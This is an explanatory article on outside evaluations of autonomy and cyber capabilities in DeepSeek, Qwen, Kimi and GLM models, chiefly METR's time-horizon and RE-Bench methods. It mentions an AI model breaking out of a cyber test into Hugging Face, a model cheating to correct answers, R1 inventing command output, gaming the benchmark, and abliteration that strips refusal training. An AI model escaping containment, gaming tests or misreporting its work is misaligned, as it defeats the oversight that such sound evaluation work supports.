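# Independent autonomy evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models

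## Why outsiders test open-weight models for autonomy

In an independent autonomy evaluation, an organization other than the developer measures how much an AI model can do without human help. Since early 2025, a nonprofit, several government institutes and a few private and academic groups have run such tests on language models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). These companies let anyone download their models, often without publishing much or any testing for dangerous capabilities beforehand. Much of what the public knows about the models' ability to act on their own therefore comes from outsiders.

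### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or it can post the file for anyone to download, run and modify. Models released the second way are called open-weight. Many people call them "open source", but the journalist Peter Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that this shorthand is imprecise, because the developers don't usually publish the training data or code.

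Open-weight models have real benefits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an organisation can host such a model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to a particular job, and not worry that the provider will change or discontinue it. Safeguards on closed models also hinder legitimate work. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, Hugging Face first tried American commercial models to investigate. Hall reports that these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

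Releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about misuse. The operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, run classifiers (filters that flag dangerous requests or answers), ban users, fix weaknesses in its safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Each of these measures requires control over access. UK AISI explains that after release, people can copy and redistribute the weights and run them on private machines that nobody monitors, and the developer cannot change or withdraw those copies. The developer may still filter requests on its own hosted service, but that covers only the customers who use it.

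Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that stays in the model when someone downloads the weights. It is weak protection, because anyone who has the weights can remove it through further training or by editing the weights directly, a method known as abliteration.

No one has a full picture of who runs these models. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, were Chinese and open-weight. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

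Evaluators can reasonably test a closed model with its safeguards in place, because the developer can keep them there. For an open-weight model, it is safer to test what the weights can do once someone has removed the safeguards. The results matter most before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. After release, they can only help other people prepare. UK AISI gives preparation as a reason for its own tests, saying that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders with access to the best closed systems time to act before similar capabilities circulate without the same safeguards.

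### Agents, scaffolds and autonomy

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make it act, an engineer wraps it in a program called a scaffold (or "harness", the term Hall uses). The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This loop continues until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the scaffold, since an agent that can read files and run code can do much more than answer a dangerous question.

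A test score therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget. UK AISI allowed five attempts at each of its short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write), and 100 million tokens for each run of its long ones. A different allowance might well have produced different scores. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, tend to be lower than those others report, and it suspects that differences in instructions, scaffolding and token budget are the reason. Adjusting these settings until a model shows its full ability is called elicitation.

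Autonomy, in these evaluations, means how well an agent completes multi-step tasks without a person stepping in. Four kinds of work come under it:

- Long general tasks, mostly in software, where the evaluator compares the agent with the time that skilled humans need. They show how far an agent gets before it loses the thread.
- Research on AI itself, such as making a training program run faster. An agent that did this well could speed up the building of its own successors.
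- Cyberattack. This covers writing exploits (code that turns a flaw in a program into control over the machine it runs on) and moving step by step through a network towards some protected data.
- Self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. For a closed model the first obstacle would be stealing the weights. For an open-weight model that obstacle is gone, because the weights are a public download, though the agent would still have to find and hold on to expensive hardware.

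The four overlap. For example, an agent that stalls halfway through a simulated attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep track of a long plan, and UK AISI concedes that it cannot tell which from its records of such runs. Evaluators often test other things alongside autonomy, including political censorship, answers to sensitive biological questions and agent hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions in an email or document so that the agent works against its own user. Hijacking tests help show whether an agent is safe to rely on, but they are a poor measure of how much it can do.

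### What failing and passing can show

Evaluators can't turn a model loose on a real company, so they rely on proxies, which are contained tasks that require some of the same skills. If a proxy is easier than the harmful act in every respect that matters, a model that fails it can't carry out the act either, which is reassuring. But a model that passes may still be incapable of the act, because the act involves difficulties that the proxy leaves out.

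One example is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network) that UK AISI uses. An agent starts with a foothold in an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, that there is no penalty for setting off an alert, and that the builders included a path to the goal. An agent that gets stuck here would be unlikely to do better against a company with active defenses. When Kimi K3 finished the range in one run, the two institutes concluded only that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

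A failed test is reassuring only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. It can also fail because the scaffold was poor, the budget was too small or its refusal training was still active. UK AISI says that its setup probably understates the abilities of open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort at elicitation. The developer of a closed model can control what customers do to it after release, but anyone can write a better scaffold for an open-weight model or train it further on the skill it lacked. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence about the same weights a year later than about the model as tested. As models improve and pass the easy proxies, evaluators who want to rule out danger also have to build harder ones.

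### The evaluators and what they have access to

METR, an American nonprofit, specialises in evaluating the autonomous capabilities of leading AI models and accepts no payment for the work. Its index, *Evaluation reports*, lists thirteen entries between March 2023 and November 2025. Ten are marked "Partnership", all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models) and are marked "No company involvement".

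Outside evaluators lack three things that a cooperating developer can provide, and the US government's work on the same models shows what each means in practice.

Early access matters most, because an evaluator with no arrangement with the developer can start only when the public does. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American assessment is dated 8 July. CAISI published its findings on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on 12 December 2025, five weeks after the model's release. In both cases the weights were already public and could not be withdrawn. Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot opened it to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test on 23 July, before the weights were due. But the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark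 of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wide. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

Outside evaluators also lack internal information. The American evaluators ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because that "seems to be" the version Z.ai itself serves, and they checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. A partner could have asked Z.ai directly. Outsiders also can't look up whether the test problems were in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

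Outsiders who want to test a model without safeguards depend less on a partnership with its developer when the weights are open. For GLM-5.2's American rivals, CAISI measured capability on versions that the public cannot get, with the system-level safeguards (the filters and monitoring around a model) switched off. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without any such safeguards. The refusal training stayed active in every model it tested, but an outsider with the weights could remove that too, given the time and the skill. Outsiders also need nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, and because the file does not change, another group can later repeat the test on exactly the same model.

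The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce, produces these American assessments. It is the government's main point of contact with the AI industry for testing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and it is also charged with assessing foreign models' adoption, security flaws and possible use for foreign influence. This mandate makes CAISI's work more likely to last than a volunteer effort, but it also puts CAISI on the American side of a rivalry with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Readers have reason to separate the press releases from the measurements, many of which use public benchmarks that others can rerun.

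UK AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. It tested open-weight models internally in 2025. In July 2026 it published its first analysis of how far they trail closed models, which Clark (2026) covered that month in *Import AI 465*. The analysis deals only with cyber capabilities, and the institute warns against drawing inferences about others.

Academic groups have no mandate or schedule for testing these models. They contribute partly by building tests that governments use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 browser flaws that both governments used on Kimi K3, and CAISI drew another set of hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. Some research groups also run their own full sets of tests, including tests of self-replication.

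In the autumn of 2026 more outsiders began testing, nearly all of them because of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in the result. They also mention an assessment that CAISI published on 17 September. The security firm Irregular tested the model in 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI has placed GLM-5.3 on its index for comparing models' cyber capabilities, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

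### The main evaluations, February 2025 to November 2026

Dates are those of publication unless the table gives another.

| Date | Evaluator | Model | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | METR | DeepSeek-V3 | Autonomous capabilities |
| 5 March 2025 | METR | DeepSeek-R1 | Autonomous capabilities |
| 27 June 2025 | METR | DeepSeek and Qwen models | Autonomous capabilities |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Benchmarks including software and cyber; agent hijacking; safeguards; censorship |
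| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Benchmarks including software and cyber; censorship |
| April 2026 (tested) | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks across several fields |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks including software and cyber; agent hijacking; safeguards |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks; simulated network attacks |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Exploit writing; simulated network attack |
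| 17 September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities |
| 29 September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Exploit writing; safeguards |
| October 2026 | Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage attack scenarios; obedience to task restrictions |
| 30 October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | Exploit writing |
| By November 2026 | Barry, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber capabilities |

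## METR's tests against timed human experts

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds about half the time. This puts different kinds of tasks, such as building a web server and breaking into one, on a single scale of minutes and hours, and lets METR compare models from different years.

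*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) explains METR's idea at length. Two weeks before it came out, METR had applied the idea to R1, which DeepSeek had released that January. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* describes the procedure step by step. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that DeepSeek trained it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. For comparison, METR included DeepSeek's V3, a conventional model released less than a month before R1.

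### Tasks and timings

METR tested R1 on 76 tasks. Seven came from RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems. The other 69 came from 27 "families", each a group of tasks with the same setup and scoring system. A web-hacking family, for example, might contain one task on SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) and another on cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers).

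METR designed the tasks to test especially the skills an agent would need to carry out cyberattacks, do AI research, or copy itself and adapt to new surroundings. It also included more ordinary software work, because it expected weak general skills to limit an agent in the dangerous areas too. Every task took several rounds of commands, and a program scored the outcome. The tasks took a person between 5 minutes and 8 hours, and METR made them all easier than the real crimes or research projects they represented.

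To time the tasks, METR hired experts in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most of them first had to pass a moderately hard test in their own field, and could then attempt only tasks from that field. They worked on the same kind of machine as the model, with the same resources. Unlike the model, they could look things up in a web browser, but METR barred them from using language models or downloading tools onto the machine. METR counted only the times of people who succeeded. For 18 of the 76 tasks, its experts lacked the necessary knowledge, so METR estimated the times by examining the tasks closely.

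### How R1 attempted a task

METR ran R1 through Fireworks, an American hosting company, rather than DeepSeek's own service, because it keeps most of its tasks private and didn't want them to end up in DeepSeek's training data. R1's open weights made third-party hosting possible, but METR had to discard about 3% of the runs because the Fireworks service was unstable and timed out.

The scaffold was a version of one called Triframe, which repeats the same cycle until the task ends:

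1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, which gives the agent a wider choice of ideas.
3. It rates each of the six proposals twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.
4. The scaffold runs the proposal with the highest average rating and returns the output, and the model plans again.

R1 could not call tools in the standard format at the time, so METR told it to write each command in a marked-off block of text. If R1 wrote several blocks, the scaffold ran the first and discarded the rest of the response. METR also deleted R1's earlier chains of thought from the record given to the model at each step, because they were so long. Before running the scored tasks, METR tested these changes on seven separate families of practice tasks, where they improved R1's performance.

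Each run could use up to 8 million tokens and 10 hours. METR ran almost every model at least five times on each task. Some tasks, such as making a program faster, have no natural point of success, so METR set a passing score for each and recorded every run as a pass or a failure.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR then had several hundred passes and failures for each model, on tasks of known length. It fitted a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The formula appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). With logarithms to base 2, so that the slope applies to each doubling of task length, it is:

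$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a human expert. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

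An agent might have, for example, a horizon of 35 minutes and a slope of 0.6 (an assumed value, not METR's estimate for R1). A 4-hour task is about 6.9 times as long as the horizon, which is 2.8 doublings. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.6 gives about 1.67, and 1 / (1 + e^1.67) is 0.16, so the agent would complete such a task about 16% of the time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below the horizon, so the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes. It could be dependable only on very short tasks, but it would still finish an occasional long one.

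To stop large task families from dominating the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of nine therefore counts for a third, and the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks. METR also added a small penalty on steep slopes, which it removed in March 2026 after deciding that the penalty was a mistake. The penalty had made every curve slightly too flat, so the 80% horizons were generally too low and the 50% horizons of the strongest recent models were too high. Removing it lowered some of those 50% horizons by 20%. Estimates for models in the middle of the range changed least, so the penalty probably had little effect on R1's 50% horizon.

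METR tracks its time horizon estimates on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains that the hours measure task difficulty and not, as people often assume, how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks about as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

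### R1 barely improved on V3

R1's horizon was slightly over 35 minutes, and V3's was slightly under 33. R1 was a little ahead of o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model from September 2024, and well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released that October. When METR raised the required success rate to 80%, the models stayed in the same order, but none had a horizon longer than 20 minutes. METR points out that automating AI research might require that level of reliability, in which case the 50% figures overstate all the models' capabilities.

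METR concluded that R1 brought no new level of danger. It found no strong evidence that the model could carry out cyberattacks, replicate itself or do general autonomous work better than a human expert could in about half an hour. METR estimated that R1 matched the leading models of seven months earlier at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of their cost, depending on which company hosted it.

The small gap between R1 and V3 surprised METR. OpenAI's move from GPT-4o, a conventional model, to the reasoning model o1-preview had brought a much larger gain on the same kind of test. DeepSeek's own results also gave reason to expect that reasoning would matter, since R1 had beaten V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, both of which consist of self-contained programming problems. But DeepSeek had reported gains of only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3 on Aider-Polyglot,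 which are closer to everyday software work. METR's result is consistent with these smaller gains. Thinking for longer seems to have helped R1 much more with solving a puzzle in one go than with working through a job in many steps.

The records of R1's runs support the same conclusion. When the model understood a problem, it could sometimes write a medium-length program correctly on the first attempt. But it was bad at the routine of acting, checking and correcting that agents depend on. It would write a command in its chain of thought and then invent the output without running the command. When instructed to return exactly one command, it occasionally returned none or several. When its code failed, it repeatedly tried to fix it without success, and METR thinks it would have done better to start over. It also used much of its token budget second-guessing itself and repeating work, even after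 the scaffold warned it that few tokens were left. In many runs it did very little. METR suspected that DeepSeek had done little training for this kind of work, and that even basic training might greatly improve R1 as an agent.

Some of these errors can ruin a 5-minute task as easily as a 5-hour one. In its later review of the method, METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too flat, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Part of the reason for R1's low 80% horizon may therefore be errors in the command format, which better training or a more error-tolerant scaffold could fix without improving the model's planning.

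### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi on a larger set of tasks

METR published its next report on Chinese models on 27 June 2025, covering a set of DeepSeek and Qwen models. According to the summary in *研究*, the Chinese version of METR's research index, the mid-2025 DeepSeek models had about the same autonomous capabilities as the leading models of late 2024.

By then METR had a larger suite of 170 tasks, which combined RE-Bench, its HCAST collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks, and a set of very short tasks. The table gives METR's estimates on that suite for the Chinese models and some American models of the same period. The figure for the original R1 comes from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, and is less certain than the others.

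| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 2 minutes |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Anthropic | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 41 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 18 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 27 minutes |
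| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 56 minutes |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 94 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 138 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 173 minutes |

DeepSeek-R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, scored between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1, which agrees with METR's summary. It scored only about five minutes higher than the original R1. Alibaba's two models were much weaker. Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year and a half earlier and which *AI Doubling Rate* lists at 5.4 minutes. But both Qwen models date from 2024 and neither is a reasoning model, so their scores are a poor guide to what Alibaba could do by the time of METR's report.

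The horizon estimates for V3 and R1 changed considerably between the two rounds of testing, although the models' weights had not. V3's fell from nearly 33 minutes to 18, and R1's from 35 to 27. METR had warned in the R1 report that its result depended on the choice of tasks. The apparent benefit of reasoning also grew. R1's horizon was only about 6% longer than V3's in March, but almost 50% longer on the larger suite. That is still far less than the difference between GPT-4o, at 9 minutes, and o1-preview, at 22. Both sets of figures therefore give some basis for METR's surprise, but only the first supports the claim that reasoning added almost nothing.

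The margins of error are also wide. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the horizon many times on random draws from its task families, tasks and runs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 28 to 94 minutes, around an estimate of 56, and for GPT-4o as 4 to 18 minutes, around an estimate of 9. If R1-0528's margins were proportionally similar, its 32-minute estimate would have a range of about 15 minutes to an hour, which includes the estimates for every leading model from o1-preview to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the models attempt largely the same tasks, and an unusually hard set of tasks would lower both estimates.

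R1-0528 had a longer 50% horizon than the older V3, but both models had 80% horizons of about 4 minutes. R1-0528 was more likely to complete long tasks but no more reliable on short ones.

Kimi K2 Thinking did better, with a time horizon of 58 minutes at the 50% level and 12 minutes at 80%. METR ran it through the hosting company Novita AI and added it to its tracker on 19 November 2025, the same day as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was three times as long. Kimi's nearest match among the American models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that autumn mentions the evaluation in one line and lists no separate report on it, so there is no public account of how Kimi failed, unlike for R1.

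### No estimate for a Chinese model released in 2026

Kimi K2 Thinking is the most recent Chinese model with a time horizon from METR. The tracker's update log, which runs to May 2026, shows no later one, and METR's research index, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists no later report devoted to a Chinese model. Governments and companies tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, but none of these models has a published time horizon.

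METR doesn't say why these particular models lack estimates. It says on its tracker that it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that people will use to assess risks from autonomous AI. The tracker also lists some American models without estimates, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Open-weight models take extra work because METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of METR's private tasks. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks for any model.

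METR also updated its task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. This brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had estimates on the old suite. One reason it left models out was that they were far from the frontier when released. None of the Chinese models has an estimate on the new suite.

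Estimates from the old suite don't carry over directly to the new one. METR reports that its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed little, from 56 minutes to 60. If Kimi K2 Thinking's estimate changed as little, it would still be about an hour. R1-0528's would be more likely to drop, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which had a similar estimate of 30 minutes on the old suite, fell to 20.

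The leading American models have since far surpassed all these figures. In March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released the month before. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over 3 hours. The longer horizon is at least sixteen times Kimi K2 Thinking's and thirty times R1-0528's. Much of the difference is due to age, because these Chinese models came out in 2025. The comparison shows how quickly the frontier moved in the months after METR last measured a Chinese model, but METR's published estimates don't show how far behind the Chinese models of 2026 are.

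METR's newest figures for American models are also its least precise. METR can locate the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and the best models now fail very few. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's winter *Progress Report* (2026) said that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, and METR now marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable. A horizon of a few hours is still well within what the suite can measure, so this limit needn't prevent METR from testing Chinese models that trail the frontier.

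### Small samples of human times

Every time horizon depends on how long human experts took to complete the tasks. In the R1 report, METR says that it had only a few human attempts per task and that times for the same task varied substantially. It had also told the experts to complete the task but had not explained how to trade speed against accuracy.

A year later METR measured how much such timings vary. About 80% of the times from single attempts were within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of the task's true length. Where METR's staff had estimated a time without a successful human attempt, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. So a task that METR lists at one hour based on a single attempt could easily be a 20-minute or a 3-hour task.

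These errors partly cancel out across dozens of tasks, but they distort results most at the long end of the scale. When timings are noisy, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the models that complete them. METR estimated that removing the noise would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take 8 hours or more. R1 and the other Chinese models of 2025 had horizons of an hour or less, so this noise should have distorted their 50% figures less than those of today's leading models.

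The human times may also be systematically too short or too long. METR leaves out failed attempts, so the times for hard tasks come only from the people who completed them, and a typical expert would probably need longer. But METR thinks its times are generally too long, because the people it hires, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, start each task without knowing the code. METR therefore compares a 2-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or an outside contractor. R1's 35 minutes might correspond to considerably less than 35 minutes of an established employee's work.

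METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and says it often accounts for a factor of two in either direction. V3's estimate fell by about this much, from 33 minutes to 18, when METR tested it on a different set of tasks.

### Tasks that are tidier than real work

METR's tasks must be scorable by a program, so each has clear instructions and a definite measure of success, which real work often lacks. METR acknowledges that some of the tasks it gave R1, such as building a web server, were much cleaner and more self-contained than the real job, and may have been too artificial to capture what an agent would need to replicate itself outside a test. Few of the tasks took people more than four hours.

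METR ran an agent on a small number of real tasks from working software developers. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *Progress Report* for summer 2025. Time horizons also depend on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates them at 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

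Some critics think these problems make the measure nearly worthless. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that it "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. The objection is strongest against people who take a long horizon as proof that a model can do a day's work in an ordinary office. It is weaker against METR's conclusions about R1. The tasks were easier than the real attacks and research they stood in for, so R1's failures on the longer ones were reassuring, provided that METR had elicited most of what the model could do. METR describes its elicitation efforts as only moderate.

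Training aimed at METR's tests could also distort comparisons between developers. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only about 14 tasks, most of them hacking challenges and machine-learning problems. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on more problems of those kinds, and the post names DeepSeek and Kimi as developers that could do so if they wanted to overtake the leaders. Keeping the tasks secret would not prevent this, because the company would only need to know what type of task to expect.

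A model trained on hacking challenges would probably become better at hacking, so this wouldn't exactly be cheating, but its horizon would rise faster than its ability to do other work. METR's figures for R1 show roughly the reverse, since the model was strong at mathematics and contest programming but its developer had apparently done little to train it as an agent. If developers have since put more effort into agent training, part of the rise from R1's 27 minutes to Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes could reflect closer practice for this sort of test. It isn't possible to separate that effect from broader improvement using METR's published numbers.

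## METR's tests of machine-learning research work

A time horizon combines many kinds of work in one number. METR also scored DeepSeek's V3 and R1 separately on AI research, out of concern that agents could speed up work on their own successors. Open weights add a more immediate concern, because much AI research consists of training an existing model to do something new. An agent that could do this unaided would help anyone who has downloaded a model adapt it, including for harmful purposes.

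### Open-ended tasks and human scores

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven research tasks. Each starts from a poor program or a damaged model, which the agent must improve as much as it can in a limited time. METR records a score rather than the pass or failure it uses for time horizons. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting version, and a score of 1 matches a solution that took an expert much longer than eight hours to write. The agent can check its score as it works.

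In one task, "Fix Embedding", the agent is given a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, are in the wrong order. The model looks up the wrong embedding for each token and can no longer predict text. The agent has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. METR bases the score on the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse. It subtracts 1.5 from the loss and takes the natural logarithm of the result. The damaged model has a loss of 10.5 and a score of 2.2, while METR's own solution has a loss of 2.8 and a score of 0.26.

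Because of the logarithm, the difficult final improvements raise the score most. If the scale from 0 to 1 is linear between those two values, lowering the loss from 10.5 to 9.5 adds about 0.06 to the score, while lowering it from 3.8 to 2.8 adds about 0.30.

For the human scores, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional experience in machine learning. It recruited them from graduate students, its job applicants and its staff's contacts, and matched them to tasks in their areas of expertise. Unlike the experts who timed METR's other tasks, they could use language models. Their average score after eight hours was 0.64, which on Fix Embedding would mean a loss of about 4.1. METR asked them to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight, and it acknowledges that pursuing both goals may have lowered their scores at both points.

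### The best of many short runs

METR gave the DeepSeek models many separate 30-minute runs at each task, rather than one long session, and kept the best result. This method is called best-of-*k*, where *k* is the number of runs. Two runs count as one hour of work, four as two hours, and 32 as 16 hours.

If a single run reaches a certain score with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs reaches it is:

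$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one run reaches a given score 5% of the time, the best of 32 runs reaches it about 81% of the time (1 − 0.95^32). An agent can therefore do well on a task that it nearly always fails, as long as something can identify a good attempt. That is easy on Fix Embedding, because a program can calculate the loss. It would be much harder in research where nobody can quickly tell which of 32 ideas is good.

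Best-of-k is also why METR used only six of the seven tasks. It left out a small experiment on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Models often did well on this task by happening to pick good numbers, and best-of-k would have given them 32 guesses, though METR thought they would not have tried different numbers on their own.

METR does not explain how it calculated R1's 16-hour score from the number of runs it reports. A 16-hour score requires 32 half-hour runs, but METR says only that it made "at least 7" runs of R1 on each task. It may have made more runs than the minimum, or it may have counted a whole batch of half-hour attempts as one run. If it had only about seven half-hour results per task and estimated the best of 32 by drawing from them repeatedly, the 16-hour score would probably be too low. A result that occurs 5% of the time has only a 30%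 chance of appearing in seven runs, and redrawing the same seven cannot produce a score higher than the best of them.

The human scores beyond eight hours are estimates too. METR used the better of two experts' eight-hour results to represent 16 hours of work, and the best of four to represent 32.

### DeepSeek's models scored well below o1

Given 16 hours per task, R1 performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), published three weeks before the R1 report, put V3 at the 24th percentile with eight hours per task. The two percentiles are hard to compare because the models had different amounts of time, but METR found R1 only marginally better than V3, as it did on the timed tasks.

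R1 with 16 hours did about as well as OpenAI's o1 with one hour. METR judged that neither DeepSeek model was likely to be good enough at AI research to speed up algorithmic progress significantly.

The reports are inconsistent about how the models rank against GPT-4o. METR rates R1 comparable to GPT-4o in its summary of the R1 results but lower in the results section. In the V3 report, it rates V3 "very slightly better than GPT-4o" in the summary but worse in the results section. The passage with the lower ranking is identical in both results sections except for the model's name, and it includes the comparison with one hour of o1's work. METR may have copied the passage from the V3 report without updating it, so the o1 comparison is less certain for R1 than the percentile is. The inconsistency doesn't affect METR's conclusion about danger, because METR ranks R1 and V3 below o1 and Claude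 3.5 Sonnet either way.

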